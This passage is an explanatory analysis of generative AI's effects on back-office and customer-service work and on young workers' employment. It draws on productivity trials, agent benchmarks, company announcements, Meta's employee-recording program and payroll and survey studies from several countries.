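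A tool that helps staff with the hard cases can save more time than one that removes the easy ones. PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) describes an adviser who used to click through about 15 screens over ten minutes to issue a discount code and now types a prompt. If a tool shortened the invoice exceptions by the same 64%, they would take 180 hours and the firm's total saving would be 78.5%. Invoices would probably see a smaller gain, because clicking through screens is easier to speed up than investigating an exception such as the ten chairs.

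The number of jobs depends on how firms use the saved hours. At 150 hours a month per clerk, 1,000 hours of work takes about seven clerks and 535 hours takes about four. A small firm with one clerk who spends half the week on invoices would save about a quarter of that clerk's time, so it couldn't cut the job.

### AI suggestions for support staff

Customer support offers better measurements of AI in office work than invoice processing, because software logs every conversation. In the best-known study, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond examined a large software company that gave its support staff an AI assistant. It suggested replies during customer chats, which staff could ignore. The company introduced the tool in stages, which allowed the same kind of comparison as in the study of Restaurant Guard. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of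 research on generative AI, reports that the customer support study covered 5,179 agents.

*AI and jobs* reports that productivity, measured as issues resolved per hour, rose with the assistant by 15% on average and by up to 30% among less experienced agents. The most skilled agents gained little. Some summaries, such as *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), give an average of 14%, the figure in an early version of the study. A 15% gain would let a firm resolve the same number of issues in 13% fewer hours.

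The assistant had learned from past conversations which replies worked, so it could pass the best agents' habits on to newcomers. Agents who followed its suggestions more closely learned faster and kept some of the improvement when the tool was unavailable. The firm and its new staff benefit, but the top performers whose habits are passed on get little in return.

A trial at Alibaba produced similar but less uniform results. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), AI suggestions shortened chats and raised customers' ratings, but customers were no less likely to come back with the same problem. The tool also appeared to disrupt the best workers' routines.

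Experienced staff can gain more than novices when AI deals with customers first. *AI and jobs* describes an experiment in which 3,144 customers were randomly assigned to 40 sales agents, some of whom had a chatbot do the early part of the work. Skilled agents used the time saved for more substantial conversations. AI's effect on the gap between novices and experts therefore seems to depend on whether it advises staff or leaves them with the hard part of the work.

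### When the AI agent handles the chat

In the Alibaba trial where 302 workers supervised an AI agent, the agent could be used only for chats about standard problems, which made up 5.8% of the total. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* reports that these chats became 16.8% shorter, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. Customers were no more likely to contact the company again about the same issue. The average length of all chats fell by 3.2%.

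The agent finished only about a third of its chats alone. In the others, either monitoring software detected a problem and passed the chat to the supervisor, or the supervisor had already stepped in. The table compares 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar ones that people handled from the start.

| What happened | Share of chats | Length | Customer's rating | Customers who came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
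| The agent finished alone | 35% | 65% shorter | 0.86 lower | No clear change |
| The problem was beyond the agent | 44% | 19% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| The software detected a frustrated customer | 9% | 41% longer | 0.93 lower | 6 points more |
| The supervisor stepped in first | 12% | 10% longer | 0.52 lower | 3 points fewer, not significant at the 5% level |

Exceptions took longer than they would have if a person had handled them from the start, which offset part of the time saved on the chats the agent completed. But chat length is an imperfect measure of labour. A worker might spend no time on a chat that the agent finishes, so the company's labour savings could exceed 16.8%.

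Customers gave the agent low ratings even when it solved their problem. The researchers think its style of communication caused this, since these customers were no more likely to come back. If they are right, a low rating is a poor sign of whether the software does the job, though a company that competes on service may still care about it.

Supervisors did worst with customers who were already frustrated. They replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than in other chats they took over. The researchers suggest that the supervisors saw little hope of rescuing the conversation. The customers may also have been harder to please to begin with. The researchers matched chats on twelve characteristics but could not match them on customers' temperament.

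Supervising the agent also improved the workers' other chats, which became 1.8% shorter and received ratings 0.09 points higher, and workers switched away from them less often. A separate team of supervisors might notice frustration sooner, but the company would lose this benefit. Those supervisors would also spend the day with unhappy customers and could gradually forget how to do the ordinary work.

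The trial took place in August 2024, and current models are much more capable. They would presumably finish more than a third of such chats, and Alibaba could give them more than 5.8% of the total.

### Whole projects without supervision

Progress since then is easiest to see in a test of much longer work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 projects already completed by professionals, mostly freelancers on Upwork, including product design, architecture, video, data analysis and administration. The average project had taken 28.9 hours and cost $633, though half took 11.5 hours or less. Together, the projects were worth almost $144,000.

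For each project, the AI agent received the client's brief and files. Three people then compared its work with the professional's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would have accepted it as at least as good. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, met this standard on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. The most common faults were poor quality (46% of attempts) and missing parts (36%). For example, one agent delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one.

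In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, while three other recent models in the comparison scored 17.9% to 21.3%. The best score had risen about sixteenfold in 13 months.

A score of 41.3% does not mean that the agent could do 41.3% of the work by value. The projects Manus completed in 2025 were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total, so it tended to succeed on the cheaper ones. Newer agents may also tend to complete cheaper projects, for the same reason that invoice software finishes the quick invoices.

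The index is also a limited guide to the back office. It leaves out projects that involve dealing with the client or working in a team, which are a large part of handling a claim. On the other hand, back-office tasks are shorter and more repetitive than a 29-hour design project, and firms can write detailed rules for them, so an agent that fails most of the index's projects might still process claims well.

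### What companies announced and what followed

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost, which had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach one, but it kept the assistant, and in November 2025 it said the software was doing the work of 853 agents. Klarna thus hired people to handle exceptions better while it continued to automate more of the work.

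In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would eliminate 45 customer service jobs because a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff's union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August the bank apologised and withdrew the cuts.

The bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week was far too low to account for 45 jobs. At ten minutes a call, that is 333 hours of work a week, or about nine full-time jobs. For 45 jobs, each call would have had to take about 50 minutes.

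IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, estimated in May 2023 that AI could replace 30%, or about 7,800, of the company's 26,000 back-office jobs within five years. Two years later he told the Wall Street Journal that AI agents had taken over the work of a couple of hundred people in human resources. Total employment had risen because IBM had hired more programmers and salespeople. IBM said its assistant for staff questions handled 94% of routine requests. In early 2026 the company announced that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year.

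A couple of hundred jobs is less than 3% of 7,800, but Krishna mentioned only human resources. IBM may also have cut jobs in other departments by not replacing people who left.

Meta made much larger cuts in April 2026, when it announced 8,000 job losses, about a tenth of its staff. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ described these and other technology companies' layoffs as savings to pay for further investment in AI. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* that Meta planned to spend up to $135 billion on equipment and buildings that year. A company that cuts staff to pay for AI has a strong reason to try to automate the work they did.

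### Outsourcing centres

Contractors in India and the Philippines do much of the work that these companies automate, answering calls and processing documents for foreign clients. Most of the support agents Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied worked in the Philippines. CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026) reports that automation is starting to take over tasks that employees in both countries used to handle.

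Outsourced work is relatively easy to automate. A client has to describe the work in detail before handing it to a contractor, and the description can later serve as instructions for software. The client can also let a contract expire or order fewer hours instead of dismissing anyone. Klarna relied heavily on outside firms for customer service, so most of the 700 agents in its comparison would have been other companies' employees.

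Low wages, by contrast, discourage automation. In the invoice example, the software saves 465 hours a month. That is worth $11,625 to a firm whose clerks cost $25 an hour, but only $2,790 to one whose contractor charges $6 an hour. Software that costs $5,000 a month would therefore save money only in the first case. As AI gets cheaper, low wages give workers less protection from automation.

Job cuts at outsourcing companies are hard to attribute to AI. Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest technology outsourcing firm, said in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2% of its staff. Its chief executive blamed a skills mismatch, not AI. Most of the cuts were among middle and senior managers rather than the people who process documents.

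### Recording staff to train AI agents

Workers have some reason to fear that monitoring could help replace them. Developers can train an agent on recordings by pairing each screenshot with what the person did next, such as choosing a menu item. The model learns to predict the action from the screenshot. A log of keystrokes alone would be much less useful, since it doesn't show what the person was responding to. Activity trackers that also take screenshots come closer to what developers need.

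In April 2026 Meta told employees in the United States that it was installing software to capture their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, along with some screenshots. The program, the Model Capability Initiative, ran on a list of work applications and websites. Roytburg reports that, according to a memo, Meta's models performed poorly at basic actions such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, and staff could help improve them just by doing their normal work.

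Meta said the recordings were only for training AI and had nothing to do with performance reviews, according to heise online's *Meta records employee mouse movements and keystrokes for AI training*. That does not address the worry that AI will replace staff. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described in a memo a time when agents would "primarily do the work" while staff gave instructions and checked the results, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. The company announced its 8,000 job cuts the same week news of the program broke.

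The program ran into trouble within weeks. Employees could not opt out at first, and Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that more than 1,800 signed a petition to abolish it. They worried that it would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. In June Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. Then an engineer discovered that people across the company could see the data, including private conversations. Meta suspended the program and said that taking part would be optional if it returned.

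Meta has not said whether it trained any model on the recordings. The case therefore shows that an employer tried to turn monitoring into training data, but not that the data produced an agent able to do anyone's job. The 8,000 people who lost their jobs can't have lost them to agents trained on the recordings, because recording had barely begun.

Meta's staff in Europe were exempt because EU privacy law does not permit this kind of recording, according to Tech Policy Press' *Meta's worker surveillance tests EU rules on AI and labor*. The exemption may not protect their jobs, since an agent trained on American employees could do office work in Dublin too. Meta also hopes to sell such agents to other employers, according to the article.

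AI companies can also obtain examples of office work without monitoring anyone. Roytburg describes reports that OpenAI asked contractors to upload real presentations and spreadsheets from previous jobs, after removing confidential material. Finished documents show a model what good work looks like, but not the steps that produced it.

Outside the office, developers are recording manual work in a similar way. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes textile workers in Karur, India, who wear cameras that film their hands to provide training data for robots. Shoba Kirubakaran, who earns $90 a month packing aprons, had worn one three times before a reporter told her what it was for.

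## What has happened to office employment

To find out whether AI has reduced office employment overall, economists use payroll records and surveys that cover many firms. Most compare occupations that AI could change a great deal with those it could hardly affect. Company announcements can't show the overall effect, since people who lose a job at one firm may find a similar one at another.

### Scoring AI exposure

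The comparison needs a score for each occupation's AI exposure, which is an estimate of how much of its work current AI could do or speed up. Many studies use scores from Eloundou et al. (2024), which are based on a list of the tasks in each occupation. As Meng and Chen (2026) explain in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a task counts in full if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if the model would need additional software to do so. For example, if a job has ten equally important tasks, of which three count in full, four count half and three don't count, its exposure is (3 + 4 × ½)/10, or 0.5.

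Researchers then sort occupations into fifths, from least to most exposed. Health aides are in the lowest fifth, stock clerks in the second, and marketing and sales managers in the fourth. Bookkeeping clerks and receptionists also have fairly high scores. A high score doesn't mean that any employer uses AI for the job, or that the AI would replace workers rather than help them.

### Comparing jobs within the same firm

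The next step is to compare how employment in these groups has changed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A simple comparison could mislead if firms with many exposed jobs, such as banks, were shrinking for other reasons. Some studies therefore compare jobs within the same firm, using a regression of this kind:

log E[y_fqt] = α_fq + β_ft + γ_qt

Here y_fqt is the number of workers in one age group whom firm f employs in exposure fifth q in month t, and E is the expected value. The term α_fq is the firm's usual staffing in jobs of that kind. The term β_ft captures anything that changes all the firm's jobs by the same proportion that month, such as the loss of a big customer. The result of interest, γ_qt, measures how far employment in fifth q has moved since November 2022 relative to the least exposed fifth.

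Suppose a firm's most exposed and least exposed jobs each had 100 young workers, and now have 72 and 90. β captures the 10% fall in the least exposed jobs, and γ is log(72/90), about −0.22. The firm therefore has 20% fewer young workers in its most exposed jobs than it would if those jobs had also shrunk by 10%.

The regression can't remove the effects of events that hit exposed jobs harder than other jobs in the same firm. For example, interest rates were already rising when ChatGPT appeared. A retailer that postpones a new website because borrowing is expensive needs fewer programmers but just as many shelf-stackers. Offshoring has a similar effect, because work that can be done from home can often be done from another country. Technology companies that hired too many young programmers during the pandemic would have cut back even without AI. All of these would make AI's effect look larger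 than it is.

People who switch between the groups also widen the gap. If the firm hires ten graduates for its warehouse instead of its finance department, it ends up with 90 young workers in exposed jobs and 110 in other jobs. The regression shows an 18% shortfall, although the firm employs as many young people as before. The regression can also miss real effects. If AI lets the firm manage with fewer people in every kind of job, β absorbs the whole reduction.

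### Young workers in American payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP for January 2021 to June 2026, covering firms that together have 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. It found no widespread displacement. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% after November 2022, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

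Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. More experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them, and base pay hardly diverged.

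About half of the 19% comes from growth in less exposed work, so it is not a count of lost jobs. Total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by only 1.9%.

The regression within firms gives smaller estimates. Relative to the least exposed fifth, young people's employment fell by about 7% in the most exposed fifth and 10% in the next most exposed. The 7% fall is not statistically significant in samples limited to firms with many young workers. Earlier versions of the study reported within-firm estimates of 13% and then 16% as their main result. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that these estimates were sensitive to how they processed the data, and they now emphasise the simpler comparison, which requires fewer choices by the researchers but does less to rule out other causes.

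In their tests, several other explanations accounted for little of the gap. It was almost unchanged when they left out computer occupations, and only slightly smaller when they left out technology firms. Adjusting for how strongly interest rates affect each occupation made no difference, though the measure they used relies on data from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation had a larger effect, cutting the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 18 percentage points to nine. The smaller figure is the better one if graduates had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may replace the kind of knowledge people learn at university, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

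ADP's customers are also larger than the average American firm. In a large household survey by the Census Bureau, the gap between 2022 and 2024 was only two points, against 13 in the ADP data. The two figures are much closer in professional, information and financial services, the industries with the most office work, at 21 points in the survey and 23 in the ADP data.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these patterns as descriptions, not as estimates of what AI caused. Their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), adds that no single study can settle the question.

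### Clerical and professional jobs

The payroll study separates clerical from professional work only indirectly, by the share of graduates in each occupation. Among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, young people's employment grew in the least exposed and fell in the most exposed. These occupations probably include most clerical jobs, such as bank teller and file clerk. Workers up to age 30 show a similar split, which suggests that a few years' experience protects clerical staff less than it protects professionals.

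In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell in both the more and the less AI-exposed ones. This could mean something other than AI is hurting young professionals, but hardly any graduate occupation has low exposure, so there is no good comparison group.

Experience seems to protect people in some jobs that need no degree. SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, compared workers by age in customer service and one other exposed occupation. Employment fell among the youngest workers but held steady or grew among older ones.

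### Danish firms that adopted chatbots

Unlike an exposure score, the Danish study *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) can identify which employers use AI. It surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 exposed occupations, from office clerks and customer support staff to lawyers and software developers.

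Humlum and Vestergaard compared people who used chatbots with people who did not, before and after ChatGPT's release. By December 2024 the two groups' earnings and hours had changed by the same amount, and the estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2%. Total hours also changed no differently at employers that encouraged chatbot use than at other employers. Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on earnings, hours or young people's jobs in any of the 11 occupations, clerical or professional, though the estimates for single occupations are imprecise.

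Early-career employment also fell in Denmark in several of these occupations, including software development, customer support, law and marketing. But young workers' share of jobs did not fall more at firms that encouraged chatbots than at other firms, and the estimates rule out a difference of more than a third of a percentage point. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, so adoption could explain at most 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33), less than a quarter of the total fall of about 0.6 points.

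One weakness of the comparison is that even in workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used them at work. If chatbots reduced the need for junior staff in both groups of firms, the difference between the groups would understate the effect. The records also end in December 2024, before AI agents could do much office work.

A firm might also stop recruiting juniors because it expects AI to do their work, even if it has not yet adopted any. *Skill Deprioritization*, a study of job advertisements from 1,820 listed American companies, found signs of such expectations by comparing companies with more and less exposure to AI in the 12 months before and after ChatGPT's release. Demand for coordination skills fell by 21.3%, and demand for skills in dividing work into tasks fell by 23%. Companies could hardly have reorganised around a chatbot within a year, so these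 declines probably reflect what managers expected, or other pressures on the same companies.

### How hiring can fall while headcount holds

Studies from other countries also find that young people have more trouble getting office jobs, but they do not find that large numbers of office workers have lost their jobs. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in the Banque de France article *Generative AI* (October 2026) that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since the end of 2022. Fewer permanent contracts also ended. Total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall in hiring at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA*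 (2026) gives a 28% fall in junior hires in office jobs. Neither figure measures how many young people AI kept out of work, because other causes also reduced hiring.

Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026) reports that Canada's national statistics office found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. In Sweden, Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) reports that young people find it harder to get jobs exposed to AI, while employment of older workers in those jobs is rising. The university's researchers attribute the overall fall in job advertisements mainly to the weak economy.

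A firm can hire far fewer young people without shrinking. Suppose a company has 1,000 office staff. In a normal year 120 leave and the company hires 120, of whom 50 are new graduates. The next year it hires 40 graduates, a cut of 20%, and the same number of other staff as before. Jobs elsewhere are scarce, so only 110 people leave, and the company still has 1,000 staff. Even if 120 had left, it would have shrunk by just 1%, a decline too small for the Danish estimates to rule out.

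The French, Danish and American findings are therefore compatible. The payroll study measures the people who would have filled the missing ten jobs, while studies of total employment mostly measure existing employees. According to Gizmodo, an Irish government report similarly found that AI-related changes have come mainly through hiring, not through displacing existing workers. Young people's share of jobs also fell in Denmark, but not because of firms that had adopted chatbots, so the Danish results conflict with the displacement explanation only on cause.

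### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, whereas American employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in a typical month. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). The labour force is about 170 million, so the 208,000 would account for only 0.12 percentage points of that rate even if none of them had found new work.

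The count could be too high because it relies on what companies say. According to Gizmodo, critics accuse companies of using AI as a scapegoat. An executive may prefer telling investors that the company is modernising to admitting that it hired too many people or that sales are weak. Companies can also be wrong about their own software, as Commonwealth Bank was when it justified job cuts with a voice bot and later withdrew them.

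AI may be one of several reasons for a layoff, and a count of layoff announcements can't show how many job cuts each reason caused. Suppose a company with falling sales cuts 1,000 jobs and blames AI, but would have cut 600 without it. The count attributes all 1,000 cuts to AI, although AI caused 400 of them.

The count could also be too low, because it covers layoffs and leaves out people whom companies never hired. Gizmodo reports that the accounting and consulting firm PwC, which also sells advice on AI, scrapped a plan to hire 100,000 people by 2026, and that its global chairman cited AI. The chief executives of Shopify and Duolingo have told staff to consider AI before recruiting anyone.

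The French Treasury's research department, DG Trésor, concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment. It finds the first redundancies attributable to AI mainly in finance and information technology, the industries most exposed to it. This gives some support to companies' claims that AI caused their layoffs, though technology companies also had the most over-hiring to reverse.

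### The case for displacement

Evidence about how people use AI is the hardest to explain in other ways. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the Anthropic Economic Index, which classifies conversations with the chatbot Claude by task and by whether the user hands the task over (automating use) or works on it with the model (collaborative use). They compared occupations on both kinds of use at once. In occupations where automating use was one standard deviation higher, employment of people aged 22 to 25 grew about 10 percentage points less. The difference was under four points for those aged 26 to 30 and not statistically significant for people in their early thirties. Higher collaborative use was associated with slightly more jobs for workers over 40 and had no clear association for young workers.

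High interest rates or a shortage of well-prepared graduates wouldn't obviously produce this pattern. Offshoring might, since tasks that people can give a chatbot through written instructions are also easy to give a contractor. But the payroll study found a similar gap in occupations that people can't do remotely, such as reception work, which weakens that explanation.

The gap has also kept widening for longer than a correction of pandemic over-hiring should last. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed. That gain had disappeared by November 2022. Relative employment has since fallen by about another 17 points, and the gap was still growing in 2026, long after interest rates had peaked.

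Government records show a similar pattern outside ADP's customers. In a US Census Bureau paper, *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) studied people aged 22 to 24 by industry and state. In the fifth of these groups most exposed to AI, employment fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer people of that age. Hiring fell immediately, which doesn't fit the idea that employers first installed AI and then found they needed fewer juniors. Managers' expectations of AI could explain the timing, but so could the interest rate rises of 2022.

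Some firm-level research also supports displacement. Meng and Chen cite a 2025 study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who found slower junior hiring at firms that had adopted AI. This seems to contradict the Danish result, but the two studies define adoption differently. The American researchers identified adopters from job advertisements that mentioned generative AI skills, which would have picked out firms building AI into their operations. A Danish employer counted as an adopter if it encouraged staff to use a chatbot.

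France's statistics office, Insee (2026), reports that employment in the computer programming industry has started to fall over the past two years in both the United States and France, while the value the industry produces has risen. A weak economy alone would normally reduce both, but companies could cut jobs while producing more if they had hired more programmers than they needed.

### The case for little effect so far

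Similar gaps opened up before generative AI existed. Meng and Chen used public data from 21 American states to measure how far young workers' employment fell relative to older workers' in exposed industries, beyond any such fall in other industries. This extra fall was about 16% in the recent period, compared with 15% during and after the 2001 recession and 18% during and after the 2008–09 recession.

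Young people in office jobs may suffer more than those in other jobs whenever firms stop hiring. Suppose a warehouse and an accounting firm both freeze hiring for three years. The warehouse still has workers aged 22 to 25, because it hired them as teenagers. The accounting firm, which hires people when they graduate at 22, has almost none. Its jobs are more exposed to AI, so the freeze creates an employment gap between exposed and less exposed jobs that AI did not cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues considered this explanation and replied that they also found a gap among workers aged 18 to 21 and in occupations that don't require a degree.

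In the earlier recessions, exposed industries cut older workers as well as young ones, whereas this time older workers' employment in them seems to have risen slightly. The shortfall is also unusually large for a period without a recession. Meng and Chen conclude that they cannot tell from their data whether AI caused the decline. Their estimate is also fragile, because the shortfall of about 12% in a household survey shrank to 2% when they gave every combination of occupation, state and month equal weight.

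*Labor Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Facius and Iacono, 2026) found small, statistically insignificant falls in employment among young workers in Norway. Repeating the analysis with a false, earlier arrival date for generative AI produced larger effects for most age groups than the real date did, so at least part of the apparent decline after 2022 continued an older trend. The American data also contain some earlier divergence, which is one reason critics, including economists at Google, objected to the payroll study as soon as it appeared (Fortune, 2026).

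Firms' reported results show little sign that AI has replaced much labour. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. Companies that cut a large part of their office staff without losing output would normally see the effect in their profits. The survey can't rule out smaller savings, especially if companies passed them on to customers or spent them on AI.

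In France, Genre and Parpais (2026) surveyed about 7,000 firms with 20 or more employees between February and April 2026. Two-thirds used generative AI, and 31% of those, or about a fifth of all the firms, had already seen productivity gains. Low overall unemployment is also consistent with a limited effect so far, but it is weak evidence about young workers. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample. If they are a similar share of the labour force, a five-point rise in their unemployment rate would add less than half a point to the national rate.

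Genre and Parpais report that the French firms expect the effect to grow over the next three years, with larger productivity gains and a moderately negative effect on employment.
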